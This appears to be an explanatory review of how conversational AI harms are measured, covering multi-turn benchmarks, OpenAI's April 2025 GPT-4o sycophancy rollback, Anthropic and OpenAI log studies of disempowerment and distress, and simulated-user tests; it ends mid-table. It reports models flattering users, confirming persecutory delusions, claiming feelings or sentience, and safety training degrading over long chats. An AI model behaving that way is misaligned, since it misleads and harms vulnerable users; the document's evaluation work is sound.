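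Lee and colleagues also pointed out that people use a language model only as part of a system, which includes the screen they type into and the hidden software that assembles each prompt. Nearly four years later, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks, the standard sets of test items that researchers use to compare models. Testers usually access the model in a way that ordinary users rarely do, so they can't know whether the product behaves the same way.

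Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sorted every safety evaluation they and their reviewers knew of into three layers, based on how much of the surrounding context it covered. They illustrated the layers with the example of false information. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported the share of evaluations at each layer.

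| Layer | What a researcher would study, for false information | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model produces false statements | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Whether people who use the model come to believe them | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Whether public trust in shared sources of information suffers | 5.3% |

The 9.1% is only a rough guide to how many tests could catch an interaction harm. It covers studies with human participants, even those where each participant read only one reply, and leaves out automated tests of long exchanges. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* and found more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023. Studies of human interaction were still rare, though somewhat more common for harms to people's autonomy.

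*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The review doesn't show whether the 9.1% share has since grown, because it covered matters such as bias, privacy and energy use, which a tester can often assess without knowing how anyone uses the model, and deliberately left out effects on people. In October 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* still described the static, single-turn format as dominant.

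### After the first reply

Ordinary tasks provide some of the clearest evidence that a model's first reply is a poor guide to its later ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models 600 instructions from standard tests. Each instruction was given either whole or in pieces, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece per message.

One of the instructions was a school math problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take before he has 60? When the problem is given in pieces, the user begins by asking only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The melting may not come up until the end. A model that answers before that will probably say three hours, when the right answer is five.

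On average, the models did 39% worse when the instructions were spread over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, fell from 90% to 64% on the maths problems. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message did about 95% as well as they had with the original instructions.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared a model's better attempts at an instruction with its worse ones. The better attempts scored 16% lower than before, but the gap between better and worse more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Tests of long conversations therefore need several runs of each one, since a single run might score anywhere in that gap.

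The models tended to fill in whatever the user hadn't mentioned yet, give a complete answer too early, and then build on that answer even when later messages contradicted it. In another experiment, the simulated user finished by restating all the pieces in one message, and GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received all the pieces at the outset, so the earlier conversation accounts for roughly the remaining 14 points.

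Models did worse even in two-message conversations, and the two built to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. However, the newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and current ones may do less badly. The experiment also used a simulated user. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply all the information. But a real user might also notice a bad answer and start again.

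*ImpactBench* acknowledges that the 39% figure measures task performance, and a wrong answer about snowballs harms nobody. Laban and Hayashi didn't test whether the same behaviour carries over to personal advice. If it does, a model might blame the flatmate after a user's first message, then interpret every later detail to fit.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives more direct evidence that safety behaviour changes too. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A user who mentions suicide for the first time may well get a hotline number, but many messages later might get a reply that breaks the company's own rules. A static test that puts the suicidal message in the first turn would record a pass.

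OpenAI's account establishes the weakness, but the company gave no figures for how often it appeared or how long a conversation had to be before it did. OpenAI was also working on a problem that even a test of one very long session would miss. Someone may mention suicide in one chat and then start another, where the model needs to take the earlier chat into account.

Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design*, separate a test's style of interaction (one turn or many) from its duration (a single sitting or months). They apply this distinction to three tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Two of the tests let people go back and forth with the model, but only one of those lasted longer than a single sitting. An afternoon is a very short time to test for emotional dependence, even if the conversation has many turns.

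Many multi-turn tests also have the wrong kind of user for detecting these harms. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these tests are often red teaming exercises, in which a tester tries to make the model misbehave. A student who talks to a companion app every evening is not trying to do that.

Tests are starting to cover more than single replies. In *DailySafe* (November 2026), a benchmark that uses images as well as text, the user pursues the same innocent task throughout, and the safety of the next step depends on something established earlier. For example, whether it is safe to pour a second cleaning product into a bath depends on whether the first was bleach. The paper compares the benchmark with four related ones, one of which scores single pairs of a picture and a question, and two of which include users with harmful aims. But a benchmark of this kind tests for accidents, so a model could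 pass it and still make its users lonelier.

### What the scores measure

Working instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever reads them, so a tester only has to classify the reply. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, finding manipulative wording in a reply doesn't show that it influenced anyone's decision.

Tests can go wrong even when the harm is in the text. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words. Some of the pairs were offensive, but one was "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could lose marks for reflecting the fact that Norway is famous for salmon.

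For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 21.7% had no definition of what they measured. Nearly half of the definitions given were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

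Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a new model that passes 71% of 200 prompts is better than an old one that passed 69%, because a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Four-fifths of the benchmarks in the review scored at least some replies by exact match with a correct answer. That method suits problems with known answers, but it can't measure whether someone has become too dependent on a chatbot, because there is no correct answer to match.

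Most of these benchmarks tested abilities such as reasoning and writing code, and only 8.1% were about alignment. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review is therefore better evidence about how people usually build tests than about any particular safety test. But if researchers often fail to define and validate measures of reasoning, they are unlikely to do better with measures of emotional reliance.

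*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites reviews that found safety scores often improve simply because models become more capable. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents such gains as progress on safety. Good scores also don't guarantee good behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

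### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The update had done well on most of the company's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had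 looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. In some cases the model's memory of the user also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the launch, the company's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test material, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and with replies on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version.

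The one discouraging sign came from staff who talk at length with each new model before release, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over their misgivings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement. But besides complimenting people, the new version encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

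A static test might well have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because flattery often shows in a single reply. A few hundred prompts in which users propose foolish ideas would probably have exposed a model that praised these ideas. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it did not require updates to pass a sycophancy test before release.

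The failure of the A/B tests is more instructive. They observed real people using the real product, as critics of static testing ask, but missed the problem because they measured whether people liked the model. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, too, people rated flattering replies more highly while becoming less willing to apologise. OpenAI had also used the same feedback buttons both to train the model and to judge the result. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them, whether or not it is good for users.

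Of all the checks, the informal conversations came closest to an interactive evaluation, and only they found any sign of a problem. But no tester explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A company can't easily hold back a release over concerns this vague, but OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. It also admitted that it had not focused enough on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year.

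It is unknown how much harm the update did. OpenAI described the model's behaviour but reported no measurements of how it affected the people who talked to it during those few days.

### The case for static tests

Developers have good reasons to keep using static tests. They can run the same prompts on two versions of a model within an hour and attribute a large enough difference in the results to the model, because nothing else has changed. A trial with people takes weeks and needs hundreds of volunteers, and models can change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

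A test can also be good evidence of a harm without measuring the harm directly. Doctors measure blood pressure, which patients generally can't feel, because long studies have linked high readings to strokes. Ibrahim and colleagues accept the same reasoning for AI. Once experiments with people have linked a behaviour to a harm, a cheap static test for that behaviour can serve as a valid warning. In the three-week trial of sycophancy, people with the flattering model ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives, which is a modest link of this kind. It gives developers a reason beyond taste to hold back an update they find to be more sycophantic.

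Static tests can use fixed prompts, but they also need evidence from people, and that evidence has its own limits. For example, attachment may not rise steadily with a model's warmth. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm model, and the warmest put them off. A tester who assumed that more warmth always means more attachment would rank some models in the wrong order.

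Tests are also easy to reuse, so people tend to apply them beyond their original purpose. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and WinoBias, two benchmarks built around the narrow task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers adopted them as general measures of social bias, and researchers later copied the approach for image generators. Of the 95 evaluations of offensive or unrepresentative output that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, 23% measured bias by whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women. Such a test doesn't detect prejudice about age, religion or disability.

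*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a sensible lesson from aviation and drug testing that researchers must keep refining their measures and make sure they apply to real-world performance. For sycophancy, that would mean repeating the human trials as models and their users change, since a link found with GPT-4o in 2025 may be weaker or stronger with a model that remembers the user for a year.

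Human trials are too expensive to run for every update, but developers can afford to test beyond the first reply by simulating conversations. Laban and Hayashi simulated more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000, or roughly two cents each. Interactive evaluation is expensive mostly because it involves people, but they are necessary for studying a harm like that of the student with the companion, where every reply is reasonable.

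## How common are the warning signs in real conversations?

Trials show how a chatbot affects volunteers who use it in a set way for a few weeks. To study everyone else, researchers have to use logs, the records that companies keep of conversations with their products. They search the logs for warning signs, such as a user saying that nobody else understands them or a chatbot reply that confirms a paranoid belief. They estimate each sign's prevalence, which is the share of users, conversations or messages in which it appears over a given period.

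### Counting without reading

Companies store more conversations than their staff could read, and many users would strongly object to staff reading them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use language models as classifiers, giving them written instructions for sorting conversations into categories. When a language model scores transcripts in place of a human rater, researchers call it a model judge.

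For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers and ran them on more than three million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's classifier for pet names, for example, gives a model a snippet of conversation with one message marked. The model then answers yes, no or unsure to whether the assistant called the user something like "honey" or "sweetie". The researchers kept the answers and never saw the conversations.

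Counts like these don't show what people were talking about. To learn this, Anthropic uses an analysis tool called Clio, in which a model writes a short description of each conversation. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model then summarises each group without identifying anyone. A researcher might read that users in about fifty conversations sent AI-drafted messages to partners, exes or relatives and often regretted it, but can't open any of those conversations.

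People still have to check that the classifiers work. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a check in which three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's labels matched theirs 94% of the time on whether the user mainly wanted something written, 90% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84% on the type of emotional conversation. The human raters had trouble agreeing on topics too, because one chat about a bad week at work can include advice about a colleague, career coaching and a discussion of burnout.

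While developing their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues noticed that some group summaries did not quite match the transcripts. If researchers see only the summaries to protect users' privacy, they can't check them against the transcripts.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation's disempowerment potential from none to severe, separately for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

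| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI lets a mistaken statistic pass | The AI validates a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
| Action | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across their life |

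The classifier's instructions are much more detailed. The rating depends partly on the stakes, so one confident reply that supports a self-diagnosis can count as moderate, while the same confidence about a film would not. It also depends on whether the user argues back. Role-play doesn't count as distorting reality, and neither does reading tarot cards as an aid to reflection, but it does count if the AI treats the cards as a reason to refuse medicine.

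A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, along with those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total, for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all 1.5 million:

| Kind of distortion potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
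|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind at the lower levels and the least common at the highest. People often ask an assistant what to text back but very rarely ask it to manage their lives.

The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the rate was under 1%. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on how many programmers use Claude. A companion app could have a much higher rate even if its model behaved the same way.

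Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, and next most often by being falsely precise about things nobody could know. It seldom invented things. The usual subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In the worst cases, Claude spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges telling users that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most reality distortion escalated during the conversation, as one would expect if users' beliefs and Claude's replies reinforce each other.

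The other two kinds were mostly steady. Users repeatedly asked questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what do I say?" and accepted the answers. Some received complete scripts for courting someone, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Users nearly always asked for this help, so a developer who looked only for models that pressure users would miss most of these cases.

### Who is at risk, and how often the harm happens

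The researchers also counted four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely. They found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on the AI for daily functioning in 1 in 2,500, and treating the AI as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900.

None of these circumstances is disempowerment in itself. Someone in crisis may get excellent help, and the researchers accept that safety should come before autonomy in an emergency. But both disempowerment potential and signs that the harm had happened generally became more common as each circumstance became more severe.

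To look for those signs, the researchers ran a classifier on the conversations with moderate or severe potential. It searched for users who had acted on a false belief, or who returned to say they regretted doing what Claude suggested. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, which is about a tenth of those with moderate or severe potential for it. It found actual action distortion in 0.018% of all conversations, about a fiftieth of those with moderate or severe potential for it. It found no actual distortion of value judgements.

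Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret sending a text message don't tell the chatbot. Someone whose values have shifted may not notice. These are good reasons to expect missed cases, but the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check this classifier against, so false alarms could also inflate the figures. Some flagged users may also have judged their situation correctly, such as one who thanks Claude for opening their eyes and then leaves their husband.

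### Is it getting worse?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers couldn't use a random sample of conversations to study the trend. Instead, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

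The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the models may be partly responsible. But the increase continued over several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People also began to discuss more personal subjects with Claude, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

Users in the sample also showed more signs of vulnerability over time. Sharma and colleagues doubt this means people's lives were getting steadily worse. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

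Better models could even produce the rise without any increase in the number of conversations that show signs of disempowerment. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, 500 of them to complain about broken code, and 30 of the 1,000 show these signs. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 30 make up 4.3% of the total instead of 3%. Until somebody repeats the count on a random sample of conversations, the trend is weak evidence that Claude was becoming worse for people.

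Users in the same sample gave these conversations unusually high approval. This was true across topics, but thumbs-ups were far rarer when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking Claude for something else in it. It is also unknown how the same user would have rated a franker reply.

Developers often train an assistant using a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. They generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select the ones it rated highest. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The result is better than the thumbs-up figures might have suggested, but it also means that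 this part of training was not correcting the problem.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has more recent figures for sycophancy. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In about 6% of these, users asked what to do about something in their personal lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those requests for guidance, or roughly 1 in 190 of the 639,000 conversations. The rate was 25% for guidance about relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was twice as high when users argued with Claude as when they didn't.

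Anthropic used what it learned to train newer models on invented relationship conversations. To test these models, the company had them continue real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data with all the improvement.

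### OpenAI's estimates

The most widely quoted figures on distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI counted users and messages, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
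| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added up, because some people show more than one sign. The two suicide figures also measure different things. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

A weekly rate gives little information about how many users are affected in a year. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.07%. If they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%. The lower figure would suggest a small group with a lasting illness, while the higher one would suggest many people in brief crises, who would need quite different help. OpenAI didn't say which is closer to the truth.

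The third row, on emotional reliance, is the closest to an interaction harm. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But its figure covers signs of "potentially heightened" attachment, which could include someone who is merely very fond of ChatGPT.

Alongside these estimates, OpenAI published test results for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader judged whether the model replied as OpenAI wanted.

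| Test | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

These scores don't measure how often ChatGPT replies badly in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had been getting wrong. This also exaggerates the improvement, since almost any other model would look better on cases chosen that way. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 on older models' failures has the same bias.

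OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 replies from the updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5, depending on the subject, which is independent support for a real improvement. But the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Guessing at random would have produced 50% agreement, so they were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 97% therefore means that the model nearly always did what OpenAI's rules require, though clinicians might well dispute some of the replies that met those rules.

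Not every later model kept the gains. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the mental health and emotional reliance tests. Early measurements on live traffic suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little confidence in either result.

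Such comparisons are difficult because the events are rare. If a company gave two versions of a model to 100,000 people each, about 150 people in each group would show heightened attachment in a week at OpenAI's rate. The two groups could easily differ by 30 by chance. Bad replies to those people would be even rarer.

Other developers report improvements too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests from real use more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT's replies have changed a great deal since October 2025, so the old scores are now mainly of historical interest. The prevalence figures are also dated, although they depend at least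 as much on who uses ChatGPT as on how it replies.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 really contains a sign of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate. A classifier catches 99% of these messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Few real classifiers are that good. In a million messages, it would do this:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 99 |
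| All others | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Only 99 of about 1,100 flags, or 9%, are correct. Harmless messages are so common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than there are real cases. Using the number of flags to measure prevalence would overestimate it elevenfold.

A researcher can subtract the expected false alarms, but they need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. If the researcher believed the rate was 0.09%, they would conclude the sign was twice as common as it is. If they believed it was 0.11%, they would conclude the sign didn't exist.

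OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote and says it tolerates some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It warns that its estimates may change materially. But its post doesn't give the false alarm rate or explain how OpenAI turned flags into percentages. If the 0.01% is a plain count of flagged messages, the classifier must wrongly flag fewer than 1 harmless message in 10,000. If OpenAI corrected the count for classifier errors, the accuracy of the result depends on how well it knew the error rate. The figures are best read as a rough indication of scale.

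The disempowerment study has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's ratings against a human's on 50 conversations, with seven ratings for each. Claude matched the human exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is an easy standard to meet, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe".

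The researchers had also deliberately filled the test with severe cases, since 50 random conversations would probably have contained none. This was sensible, but it means the test can't show how often Claude calls a harmless conversation severe. Claude found severe reality distortion potential in roughly 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it rated in full. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of them, nearly half of its severe cases would be mistakes, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule that out.

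Some of the mistakes are known. The classifier for people who treat the AI as their master also flagged people who made the AI call *them* master. On a separate sample, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe for potential or for one of the four circumstances.

Heavy users also trigger more false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 10 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of being flagged that week, and someone who sends 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Heavy users would therefore appear more troubled even if they were no different from anyone else. Phang and colleagues note that their method can cause this when it checks conversations message by message. For ChatGPT traffic, they had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole, which reduces the problem.

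### Heavy users

Phang and colleagues studied how emotional conversations were distributed among users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud, in late 2024. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who used it most, added any new ones to the study and followed them from then on. They compared this group with randomly chosen users of the feature.

The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 of the heavy users who wrote or spoke mainly in English. For most signs, the typical person triggered the classifier in less than 1% of conversations, if ever. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of these users. A small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations, but an average over all users would almost completely hide this group.

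Over about three months of heavy use, most warning signs stayed level or became less common for most people, while a small group showed a clear increase. Conversations did not generally become more emotional. This is some evidence that heavy use does not make everyone dependent, though some people may still become so.

The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence in their chats, so the classifiers were detecting something that users recognised in themselves. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice feature was at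 first available only on phones.

Counting individual conversations is least informative for heavy users. In Anthropic's appendix, a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations included on average no more than 1.15 emotional conversations of any given type per person. Such a sample is good for estimating how common a topic is, but it can't show what happens to one person over many evenings. Sharma and colleagues likewise rated each conversation separately, so they could not detect dependence that builds up across conversations.

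### Why a flag is not a diagnosis

A psychiatrist who suspects psychosis can talk to the patient, ask how long the symptoms have lasted and rule out other causes, but a classifier has only the text. A message about strangers stealing thoughts may come from someone who is ill or from someone describing his brother's illness. OpenAI therefore refers to "possible signs".

People in trouble may also write nothing that sets off a classifier. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* gives the example of a student who asks for help with coursework and mentions, at different points in a long chat, that they are sleeping badly, eating less and missing classes. Each remark is ordinary, but together they should cause concern. The student with the companion might show even fewer signs, since they could drift away from their friends without ever mentioning it.

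Even a correct flag doesn't show that the chatbot did any harm. OpenAI's post includes a sample conversation in which a user believes aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says kindly that no aircraft can do this and suggests talking to a professional. A real user who wrote that message would presumably count towards the 0.07%, although ChatGPT may have helped them.

Many people also turn to chatbots because they are already struggling. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI went to it for help. A popular assistant's logs would therefore contain many conversations with distressed people even if the assistant never made anyone feel worse.

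*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who say chatbots harmed them, many of them members of a support group. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These percentages are much higher than OpenAI's because the researchers sought out the worst cases. The percentages help describe what a spiral looks like, but they can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. Researchers outside the AI companies usually have to work with small samples like this one, from users willing to share their chats. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), for instance, uses transcripts donated by 130 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI.

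Phang and colleagues' work on voice shows that chat logs can mislead researchers about causes. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text in a trial with MIT, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more of these signs. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

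## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Trials take weeks and may harm the volunteers, and most chat logs belong to AI companies. Simulated users avoid these problems. Researchers can have one play a lonely teenager or a jealous husband and test a new model on the day of its release, without hurting anyone if the conversation goes badly. They can also run ten models through the same scenario and compare them. But the results apply to people only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one, and if the model judging the conversation flags what a person would.

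### How a simulated test works

The researcher first defines a behaviour precisely enough that someone reading a transcript can say whether it occurred. For example, "invites the user to weigh the options against their own priorities" is precise enough, but "respects autonomy" is too vague.

The next element is a scenario, such as one in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* where a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. The scenario describes the learner's circumstances and reason for asking, and gives the simulated user the hidden aim of getting a straight answer without doing any of the thinking. It also includes anchors, which are things to bring up at particular turns. For instance, the learner might mention at turn three that enrolment closes soon.

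A language model then plays the learner. Before each message, it writes a plan that the model under test never sees, and software adds occasional typing errors. After up to six turns, a model judge reads the transcript alongside the definition of the behaviour and decides whether it occurred. A clear comparison of the two courses doesn't count unless the model also invited the learner to help weigh them.

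Without anchors, two runs of the same scenario can diverge. When conversations were repeated in ImpactBench, pairs of runs differed in whether they covered a given objective 6% of the time with anchors and 19% without. Anchors make models easier to compare, but they also make the simulated learner more single-minded than most real learners.

### Fourteen human-like behaviours

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first fully automated tests of this kind, which measured how often models present themselves as human. The paper lists 14 behaviours in four groups: claiming to be a person, claiming to have a body, expressing inner states such as feelings, and building a relationship with the user through things like empathy and validation. In one transcript, a simulated user who got anxious at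 parties asked how the model dealt with such situations, and the model replied that it had found deep breaths helpful.

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight scenarios, ranging from friendship to planning a trip. That produced 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. All four validated the user in more than half of their messages, and human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

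For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a test of single replies would have missed them. This doesn't prove that the conversation changed how the model behaved. If a model had the same small chance of claiming a childhood in each of five replies, about 80% of first appearances would still come after the first turn. A reply was more likely to be human-like when the previous one had been, especially if the model had claimed feelings or a body. This is better evidence of such a change, though it may partly reflect the subject, since some conversations invite such claims throughout.

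Ibrahim and colleagues then checked their measure against people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. People rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The first group's written descriptions of the chatbot also used more human terms, though this difference was less clear.

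The two versions were designed to be very different, so the experiment can't show whether users would notice the smaller differences between commercial models. It also doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as human-like hurts anyone. But it does link what a simulated test measures to a change in real people, and few simulated tests have such a link.

### ImpactBench

The broadest simulated test so far is ImpactBench, which a team led from the MIT Media Lab published in October 2026. The team took criteria from 26 benchmarks, some written for the project by outside experts, and turned them into 809 metrics. Each metric is one behaviour, labelled as either desirable (460) or harmful (349) for the user. The team tested ten models on three scenarios per metric, each in a teen and an adult version, which produced 48,540 conversations.

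Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%.

| Model | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
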